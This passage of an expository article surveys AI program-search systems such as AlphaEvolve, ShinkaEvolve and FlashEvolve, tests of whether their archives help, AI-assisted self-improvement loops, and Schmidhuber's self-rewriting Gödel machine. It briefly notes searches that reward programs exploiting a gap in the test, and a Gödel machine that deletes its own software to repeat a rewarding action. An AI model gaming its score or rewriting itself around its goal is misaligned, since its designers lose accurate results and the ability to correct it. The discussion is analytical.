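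Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved that the construction works, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand. The four-dimensional construction was also close to one in a published paper. The team hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, though it may have been in Gemini's training data.

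### Where it failed, and how much the experts did

AlphaEvolve fell short of published results on some of the 67 problems. It does best when small improvements to an answer raise the score smoothly, so its success can depend on how the user defines the score. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch each other. If the score is the number of touching cylinders, an arrangement scores no higher when one more cylinder almost touches the rest. When the team based the score on the distances between cylinders instead, the search was faster and more successful. A badly chosen score can also draw the search towards trivial answers, or reward programs that exploit a gap in the test.

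The effect of expert advice is clearest for Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite version of the plane, which has *q*² points in total. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set. When *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of 1,030,000.

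The team then repeated the experiment, adding only the size of the best known set to the prompt, not how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points and eventually matched the known size. Herrmann and Pallez had a similar advantage over FunSearch when they looked for their bin-packing rule.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better bound than AlphaEvolve or the earlier literature had.

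Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better for an expert in the problem than for other users. They base this on experience rather than a controlled test, but other accounts agree. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The few hours that Georgiev and colleagues report cover only the preparation of a first run. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) thinks that language models get too much of the credit for such systems, and that most of the results come from well-designed test environments. Two experts, Gómez-Serrano and Tao, also suggested most of the problems in DeepMind's first set that led to discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

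Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Other kinds of AI have since made more progress on such problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's Astra model that resolve or advance longstanding problems. One is the existence of non-sofic groups, an old question in algebra.

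### Does AlphaEvolve improve itself?

Google first used the system in its data centres, where a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a rule to reduce this waste. The rule gives each machine a score of −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*) for a job, where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

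A machine scores −3 if a job needs half of its free processors and half of its free memory, and −5.8 if the job needs half of the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory. The rule therefore gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use similar shares of both free resources. Among those, it ranks the emptiest machine highest, whereas best fit in bin packing chooses the fullest bin that has room. Google tested the rule in a simulator and on workloads that the search hadn't used, then applied it to all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity.

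The claim of self-improvement rests on a different project. Training a Gemini model requires multiplying very large matrices. Low-level code called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the matrix shapes. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected, and the team kept the other half to check the result. The arithmetic stayed the same, so a bad edit could slow the kernel but not make its output incorrect.

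The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had written, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so AlphaEvolve can't repeat this gain many times on the same code. The search took days. It replaced several months of engineering according to the white paper, but weeks according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues.

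People chose the kernel, collected the shapes and wrote the evaluator before the search, and put the new rule into use afterward. AlphaEvolve benefits only once Google has trained another Gemini model and the team has started using it to write edits. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the loop takes "on the order of months". A 1% saving makes the next model cheaper to train, but more capable only if Google spends the savings on more training. The project also left AlphaEvolve's own code unchanged, so this is far from the accelerating improvement that Wen and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

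DeepMind's other work on AI infrastructure has similar limits. AlphaEvolve made a kernel that lets a model process its input 32% faster, but the kernel was for running a finished model rather than training one. Human experts also had to confirm that the new code was correct for all possible inputs. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips too, though other design software independently caught the same flaw. Training new Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones would be a more direct loop, which Novikov and colleagues describe as a natural next step.

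A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, which Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, describes as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so the loop still has to be judged by the 1% from 2025.

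### Commercial release

Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available on 9 July 2026. Customers provide a working program and an evaluator. Google's service writes variants of the program, and the customer's own computers test them and send back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

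Google's examples include the payments company Klarna, which doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in about 200 iterations. Google selected these success stories, so they don't show how often customers get nothing useful.

A laboratory at Old Dominion University claims too much when it says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature", because Gemini's training data could well have included the formula.

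The product still depends on people to define success. An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says that the company's engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Google Cloud advises against using AlphaEvolve on problems such as linear programming, where existing exact methods will probably do better.

### Which components matter?

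The white paper includes ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tested five reduced versions:

- The model receives the initial program every time, so nothing builds on earlier results ("no evolution").
- The prompt contains no information specific to the problem.
- The instructions in the prompt don't evolve.
- Only one part of the program evolves, the formula for the error that gradient descent reduces.
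- A single small model writes all the edits.

All five versions did worse than the full system. For the kissing number, the team tested only two versions, one without evolution and one without problem-specific information, and both also did worse. Each result is an average over three runs. The gains from stronger models and from evolving the whole file fit DeepMind's explanation of why AlphaEvolve outperforms FunSearch.

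Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that costs about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem about the overlap of a function with a shifted copy of itself, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still better value, and many cheap runs beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding an occasional cheap model sometimes gave better results than using only strong ones, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions made the candidates more varied.

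Only the "no evolution" result bears on the archive. It shows that building on earlier programs works better than starting from the same program each time. But a hill climber, which keeps only its best program, also builds on earlier programs. The white paper doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with a hill climber, so its results don't establish whether AlphaEvolve needs the islands, the cells or the lower-scoring programs they preserve.

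## Tests of whether the archive does the work

Testing whether an archive helps requires comparing a system that has one with a simpler search that uses the same model, prompt, evaluator and budget. AlphaEvolve's ablations include a version without evolution but don't include a hill climber, and outsiders can't add one because Google hasn't published the code. Most tests therefore use open-source systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two searches that each fit in a single Python file and never use the score to pick parents. The simple searches did about as well.

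The researchers had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. Risi works at Sakana AI, which built it, and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there. ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs.

### How ShinkaEvolve works

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) aims to match AlphaEvolve's results with far fewer programs. The system keeps a fixed-size archive, divided into islands that all start from the same program. The best program on each island never migrates. The prompt contains a parent and several other archived programs, some top scorers and some picked at random.

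One of its parent-selection rules, inspired by the Darwin Gödel Machine's, gives each program a weight that is the product of two numbers. The first rises with the program's score, from near 0 to near 1, and is 0.5 for a program with the median score. The second is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of children the program already has. A median program with no children has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A program far above the median with nine children has a weight of about 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, so the median program is about five times as likely to be the next parent.

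ShinkaEvolve is also designed to avoid testing near-copies. It compares each new program's code with that of the other programs on its island, and if the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Another component sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements.

ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is on circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. It reached a sum of 2.63598 with about 150 programs, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

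AlphaEvolve's white paper doesn't include a comparison with a hill climber, but Lange and colleagues compared one with their weighted rule on the same problem. The hill climber improved quickly and then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving. They also tested a search that always edits the starting program, and it did worst. An archive should produce this pattern on a deceptive problem, but they compared the three searches on only one problem, and later work showed how much the result on it depends on the prompt.

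### Two baselines that ignore the score

The first baseline in Gideoni and colleagues' study is independent sampling, which uses no parent programs and no archive. It sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs every program that comes back, and keeps the best.

The second is sequential conditioned sampling. It samples 20 programs from the model, then 20 more in each later round, using a prompt that includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous round that ran successfully. After ten rounds it starts over without any earlier programs. This search builds on earlier programs, but any program that runs is as likely to reach the next prompt as the top scorer, and no program is kept for more than one round unless the model copies it. The prompt lists the three programs' scores, so the model can still favour the better ones.

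The team took nine problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper and gave each method $20 per problem. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained little expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 rounds on this budget. The team adjusted some of its settings because it wasn't competitive with the defaults. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

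| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
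| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling won on two and lost on five. So the baselines weren't clearly better, but ShinkaEvolve's islands, parent rule and novelty filter also gave it no clear advantage over a search that ignores scores. The baselines needed one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve about ten, because the baselines can test many programs at once.

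The kissing number problem fits this conclusion least well. All three methods fell more than 150 spheres short of the best arrangement mathematicians had before AlphaEvolve. The methods started without any known arrangement, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. If some problems reward a long series of small improvements, this is probably one of them, but a $20 budget was too small to test that.

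### The search space and the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues think the way people set up a problem matters more than the search method. Their main example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, a description of the function as a mixture of waves. The two can't both stop being negative very close to zero, and the problem is to find how close they can get. The search builds a function by adding standard pieces together and choosing how much of each to use.

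With the earlier formulation, which allowed four pieces, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The team then rescaled the pieces, to avoid numerical errors in longer sums, and allowed eight. All three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation therefore lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had, and the choice of method made no difference.

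However, this example is unusually favourable to their argument. The original version leaves only three numbers to choose, which almost any competent search can do. On the kissing number problem, the methods did not all reach the same limit, and none came near the known limit.

The prompt may also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, suggests putting larger circles in the middle, and recommends particular optimization routines. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its record total in all three runs. With a prompt that only described the task, it did so in one of three. Six runs are too few to rule out luck, but ShinkaEvolve's rivals used other prompts, so the difference casts doubt on the claim that it needs fewer programs than they do.

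The same hints made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, giving every method the same expert prompt isn't entirely fair either.

Hints also had a large effect in computer systems research. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a way to spread a model's work evenly across graphics chips. The search stalled after 12 rounds. When the researchers suggested allocating capacity in proportion to demand, the score rose by 28%, while a run that kept the generic prompt made no further progress.

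### How noise flatters the winner

Unlike the total radius of a circle packing, an agent's score varies from run to run, because the language model inside it doesn't always give the same answers. Gideoni and colleagues studied this variation with AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each search designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, that could make at most ten model calls per question. It tested every scaffold three times on the 2024 questions and picked the one with the highest score. The team then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

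Lange and colleagues had reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold outperformed majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In the new test, majority voting did better on the 2025 questions than the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling, and ADAS, an earlier system that designs agents. All three scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the two years, while majority voting lost about 5.

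Part of the extra drop comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that more than 60 tests per question would be needed to reduce the standard deviation, the typical size of the random error, to half a percentage point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so with three tests the standard deviation is about 0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points.

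Suppose a search tests 50 scaffolds, each with a true accuracy of 40%. About two-thirds of the measured scores will lie between 38% and 42%, but the highest will average about 45%. The search picks that scaffold and appears to have gained five points, but a new test brings the score back to 40%. The apparent gain grows with the number of scaffolds tested, and with 500 equally good ones the highest score averages about 47%. Five points of luck plus the five that majority voting lost on the newer questions add up to nearly the drop the team observed.

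When the team tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, their scores on the 2024 questions fell too. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

The team's remedy is to test every scaffold briefly, then retest the top 20% more thoroughly, which costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly. When the team did this and compared scaffolds by the spread of their scores as well as the average, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

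An archive can make the problem worse if it stores a scaffold's first score and never retests it. A scaffold that scored well by luck then stays near the top and gets more children than its true performance justifies. Those children inherit a design that was no better than the others.

### Refinement against archives

Gideoni and colleagues also compared the baselines with AIDE, which grows a tree of programs and always extends the best one, on ten data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one graphics chip for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Almost no program ran at the first attempt, so the team had to add a step for the model to fix its own errors. Learning from earlier attempts clearly helped here, whether or not the search selected by score.

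The last test used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests in which the best approximate solution wins. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten, which surprised the team. This may be because ShinkaEvolve works strictly one program at a time and can keep building on a poor approach.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment on ALE-Bench. Each search could use 600,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per problem, about four dollars' worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every model call counted toward that limit. The team ran 40 problems three times each and recorded its predictions beforehand. It adapted ShinkaEvolve to start from the problem statement alone, as the other searches did.

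| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes each program from scratch | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1,402 |
| Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| Revises a program for six turns, then starts over | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

The fourth search, which the team calls independent refinement, is a series of short hill climbs. At each turn, the model receives the best program from the current attempt, plus the latest one if it did worse, along with their test results and error messages. The team's own design, FlashEvolve, usually starts a new attempt from the best program so far and sometimes asks for a completely different approach. These additions produced no clear gain over independent refinement. OpenEvolve, which also has an archive, scored about 200 points below both in a related test.

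The archive did so badly partly because other archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt. As a result, the system used about 22,000 tokens for every program it tested, compared with 11,000 for independent refinement. But token use doesn't fully explain the result. With twice the budget, ShinkaEvolve tested more programs than FlashEvolve had and still scored 108 points lower. It also gained less from each program.

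This seems to contradict Lange and colleagues' finding that a hill climber stalls, but restarts may explain the difference. A hill climber that always starts from the same program, like the one in the packing test, can get stuck in the same place every time. Here the model wrote a new first program for each attempt, so the attempts could begin with quite different methods. Restarts provide some of the variety that islands are meant to preserve, without filling the prompt with old programs. The evidence that restarts help is mixed. Revising one program without restarts scored about 100 points less in the main test, but the difference wasn't clear when each search could check its programs on 50 public test cases instead of five.

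Xu and colleagues' result held on two more sets of problems, including ten contests that took place after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. FlashEvolve beat the adapted ShinkaEvolve in nine of them. The comparison with archives still relies on one language model and the team's own adaptations. ShinkaEvolve also gained 54 points when its budget doubled. An archive might be more useful in longer runs, once short attempts no longer produce anything new.

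### Evidence in favour of archives

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because the experiments were expensive. A second run could change several of the narrow wins and losses. They didn't run AlphaEvolve, and results from $20 budgets are weak evidence about searches that cost far more. They expect the results to hold at larger budgets, and cite a May 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, on budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

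The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *CodeEvolve*, which compares its system with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. All three systems used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the same number of tests, with three runs per problem. CodeEvolve found the best answer on six of nine problems. On the packing of 26 circles, it averaged 2.636, against 2.550 for OpenEvolve and 2.476 for ShinkaEvolve.

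All three of these systems keep archives, so the ranking doesn't show that archives help. CodeEvolve's ablations are more relevant. They compare the full system with a plainer evolutionary search and with a version that gave the model only the starting program each time. The full system did better than both on every problem. On the packing of 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result, and both the MAP-Elites grid and the pattern of migration between islands were important to that result.

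The same ablations separately tested showing the model a program's ancestors and showing it unrelated programs as inspiration. The versions with only ancestors never beat AlphaEvolve on 32 circles, but those with only unrelated programs did. This suggests that an archive helps bring in ideas from other lineages, not just continue a good one.

These results also call for caution because the most detailed ablations cover only one problem and one model. The version without evolution was also a weak baseline, because it repeatedly prompted the model to edit a starting program that was often trivial, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling let the model write freely.

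The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a fairly small model. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in their runs. A weaker model may need several earlier programs to reach an idea that a stronger one produces directly. Testing this would require running strong and weak models both with and without an archive.

Case studies of computer systems give more examples but fewer controlled tests. Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on ten research tasks, using two language models and three runs of 100 rounds each. OpenEvolve had the best average in nine of the 20 combinations of task and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six, including ties. No design dominated, which is consistent with Gideoni and colleagues' view that the details of the search matter less than the setup. But all three systems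 keep archives, so the study can't show what happens without one.

One experiment offers some support for variety. The task was to reorder the rows and columns of a table so that a language model could process it with less repeated work. When every island started from the best published program, the score never exceeded 0.74. When the islands started from several quite different programs, one island reached 0.7755. The variety came from the researchers' choice of starting programs, and the islands at most helped to keep it.

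*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind, describes what looks like a stepping stone. The researchers used OpenEvolve to find a way to spread work across graphics chips. The system found a zigzag pattern that deals out jobs in order of size, first from left to right and then from right to left. At first the pattern didn't help, and it sometimes made the balance worse. Later programs used it at several stages of the calculation, and the final version took 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for the best version the researchers had from an AI company.

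This would be good evidence for archives if the fast program descended from one of the lower-scoring programs, but the model could also have found the same pattern twice. The December study repeats the account in nearly the same words but applies it to ShinkaEvolve, so it is hard to know how closely the account describes either search. The October paper also says that different students had used very different settings and that systematic ablations were still needed.

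### AI discoveries outside these tests

These experiments all use problems on which a computer can score each attempt. But some of the most important algorithms that AI found in October and November 2026 have guarantees that cover every possible input, so they need a proof. Anthropic's method for the logic problem 3-SAT takes less than exponential time, and OpenAI's method for linear programming is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Timing a program on examples could guide the search for such an algorithm but couldn't confirm its guarantee. The finished algorithm also doesn't show whether an archive helped to find it.

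Anthropic has described the process behind an earlier result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks. The model decided which ideas to pursue, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a fixed rule to pick the next program to modify. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, more than 50 times the entire budget Xu and colleagues allowed per problem.

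## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

The systems described so far measure how good a program is by running it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber described the design in a 2003 technical report, *Gödel Machines*, and published a version of it as a book chapter in 2007. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves and used them to show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it.

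The Gödel machine's changes would be the opposite of blind variation. In Simonton's terms, *v* would be close to 1, because a proof would establish a rewrite's expected value before the machine tried it.

### The design

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. The rewrite is a small program, *switchprog*, that can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

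The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of the memory, which include the software itself
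- the utility function, a formal statement of the machine's goal

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

The searcher looks for proofs by running "proof techniques", short programs that build a proof one step at a time from a fixed set of instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two theorems". None of the instructions can add an invalid step. Each technique gets running time in proportion to a probability set in advance, which is higher for shorter techniques. In round *i*, a technique with probability *P* runs for up to 2ⁱ × *P* steps. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. By the end of round 20, the whole search has used at most about two million steps.

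The search succeeds when it proves a *target theorem*, which has this form:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

Here *s*(*t*₁) is the machine's entire memory at a time *t*₁ in the near future, and *Env*(*t*₁) is the state of the environment at that time. The switchbit is one bit of the memory. If it is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the machine carries on as before. The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set to this value". The utility *u* is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from then until the end of its life:

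*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E_μ[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

In this formula, *r* is the reward at each time step and *T* is the last step. E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution μ. μ may be unknown, but it belongs to a set *M* of distributions that the axioms allow.

The target theorem states that the machine can expect more reward if it switches at *t*₁ than if it doesn't. The time *t*₁ lies in the future because checking the proof takes a while, and the machine doesn't switch if *t*₁ is too close. A relaxed version of the theorem replaces > with ≥, so the machine also accepts changes that leave its expected reward the same.

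### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine rewrites itself, switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find some other rewrite. The proof is that a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite it might find later.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching instead, it will find rewrite B in ten hours and earn 13 points an hour from then on. Switching to A would earn 1,200 points and waiting for B would earn 100 + 1,170 = 1,270, so the target theorem for A is false. If A kept the searcher, and finding B still took ten hours, the machine could adopt A now and B later for 120 + 1,170 = 1,290 points,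 and the theorem would be true. A hill climber would adopt A in both cases because A immediately raises the hourly score.

The theorem shows only that the rewrite is better than what this machine and its searcher would otherwise go on to do, so the new program may not be the best possible one. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so any rewrite would pass.

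Consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom gives a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is really five, the machine can correctly derive a rewrite that leaves the robot without power halfway home. The utility function also has to express what the designers want. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine maximizes its utility by repeating one pleasure-giving action forever, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the current one, so a mistake in the original goal is likely to persist.

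### A provable rewrite and an unprovable one

Suppose the problem solver adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, which takes *n* steps. The rewrite uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes three steps. Both give 1 when *n* = 1. If they agree for some *n*, then for *n* + 1 the loop gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, and so does the formula. They therefore agree for every *n*.

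Suppose each task runs this subroutine 1,000 times with *n* = 1,000 and needs a million steps for everything else. The rewrite shortens the task from 2,000,000 steps to 1,003,000. With two billion steps left, the machine completes 1,994 tasks instead of 1,000, even if the switch takes 10,000 steps.

The target theorem must also compare switching now with waiting, because the machine might find the same rewrite, or a better one, later. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, not calculate either utility, and thinks this may be easy when a rewrite makes a subroutine twice as fast. The proof is easiest when nothing could be better than the rewrite. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, so a short proof can show that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing.

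Suppose the machine is a coding agent built around a language model, and the rewrite gives it a tool for searching a large codebase. The machine might prove that the tool returns every matching line. It cannot prove that the agent will fix more bugs, because that depends on how a model with billions of weights uses the tool and on which bugs people report. Schmidhuber's design lets the machine run a program and record the output as a theorem, so it could establish that the agent fixed 120 of 200 old bugs with the tool and 100 without it. To conclude anything about future bugs, it needs an axiom saying that they will resemble the old ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this kind of change and tests whether it helps instead of proving it.

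### The cost of finding a proof

Checking a proof is quick, but finding one can take far too long. If a technique produces the proof in *f* steps, the search needs roughly *f*/*P* steps to find it, where *P* is the technique's probability. Computer scientists call this optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant, 1/*P*, can be enormous. If each instruction is one of ten equally likely choices, a particular technique of 50 instructions has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and no computer could search long enough to find it.

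Schmidhuber replies that the machine can prove and install improvements to its own searcher. Earlier universal search methods can't do this, so they keep constant factors that, by Schmidhuber's estimate, typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the original, slow searcher still has to find the first improvement. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems a builder should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

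In their survey, Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues call the Gödel machine the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. They think older self-modifying systems progressed slowly because they searched vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models make that search much smaller.

### Axioms about the world

Engineers can write axioms for a processor, but nobody has a complete set for the people, markets or software that an AI agent deals with. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can be very weak, for example only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. He adds that any assumption precise enough for a scientific paper can serve as an axiom.

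However, the machine can prove little from weak axioms. Suppose they allow two environments, one in which the search tool saves the agent an hour a day and one in which it wastes an hour a day. The machine can't prove that the tool helps, because in one permitted environment it doesn't. If the designers add an axiom that the first environment has a probability of 90%, the machine can prove an expected saving of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 hours a day. But this result is only as reliable as the designers' estimate of the probability.

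Even the hardware axioms are idealized, since real hardware makes errors. Schmidhuber accepts this and suggests that a realistic machine would prove statements that hold with a certain probability.

### Truths that no proof reaches

A Gödel machine never makes some rewrites that would help, because its axioms can't prove that they would. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that every automatic gate for self-changes has a limit of this kind. It proves that no such gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and nothing else.

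The proof constructs a program *q* that runs the gate on *q*'s own code. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0, which is not an improvement, and if the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1, which is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases. A randomized gate with an error rate of at most one third can't exist either. Moser and colleagues say that the mathematics is classical and that this first result is close to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

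A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad rewrite, but it misses some good ones. Schmidhuber answered the objection from Rice's theorem by noting that the theorem concerns infinite sets of functions, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. He also argued that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, people can't do much about it either. The second reply is weak, because engineers regularly adopt changes on evidence that falls well short of proof.

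Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example of how evidence differs from proof. A learner tries to discover a secret rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum is odd. It asks a teacher about 3, 5 and 6, and hears "even", "odd", "odd". The rule that adds the last two digits fits all three answers, but so does the rule that looks only at the third digit from the end, and the two rules disagree about 1. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 1 instead, the answers determine the rule for every number, because the learner knows what form the rule takes. Lu also proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary programs which questions would be enough, so someone who understands the particular problem has to supply that information.

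### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a Gödel machine considers replacing itself with a successor that will also act only on proofs in the same formal system *T*. The machine can't justify the switch simply by arguing that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, and that whatever it has proved to be good is good, because *T* can't prove the second premise.

Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says:

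If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

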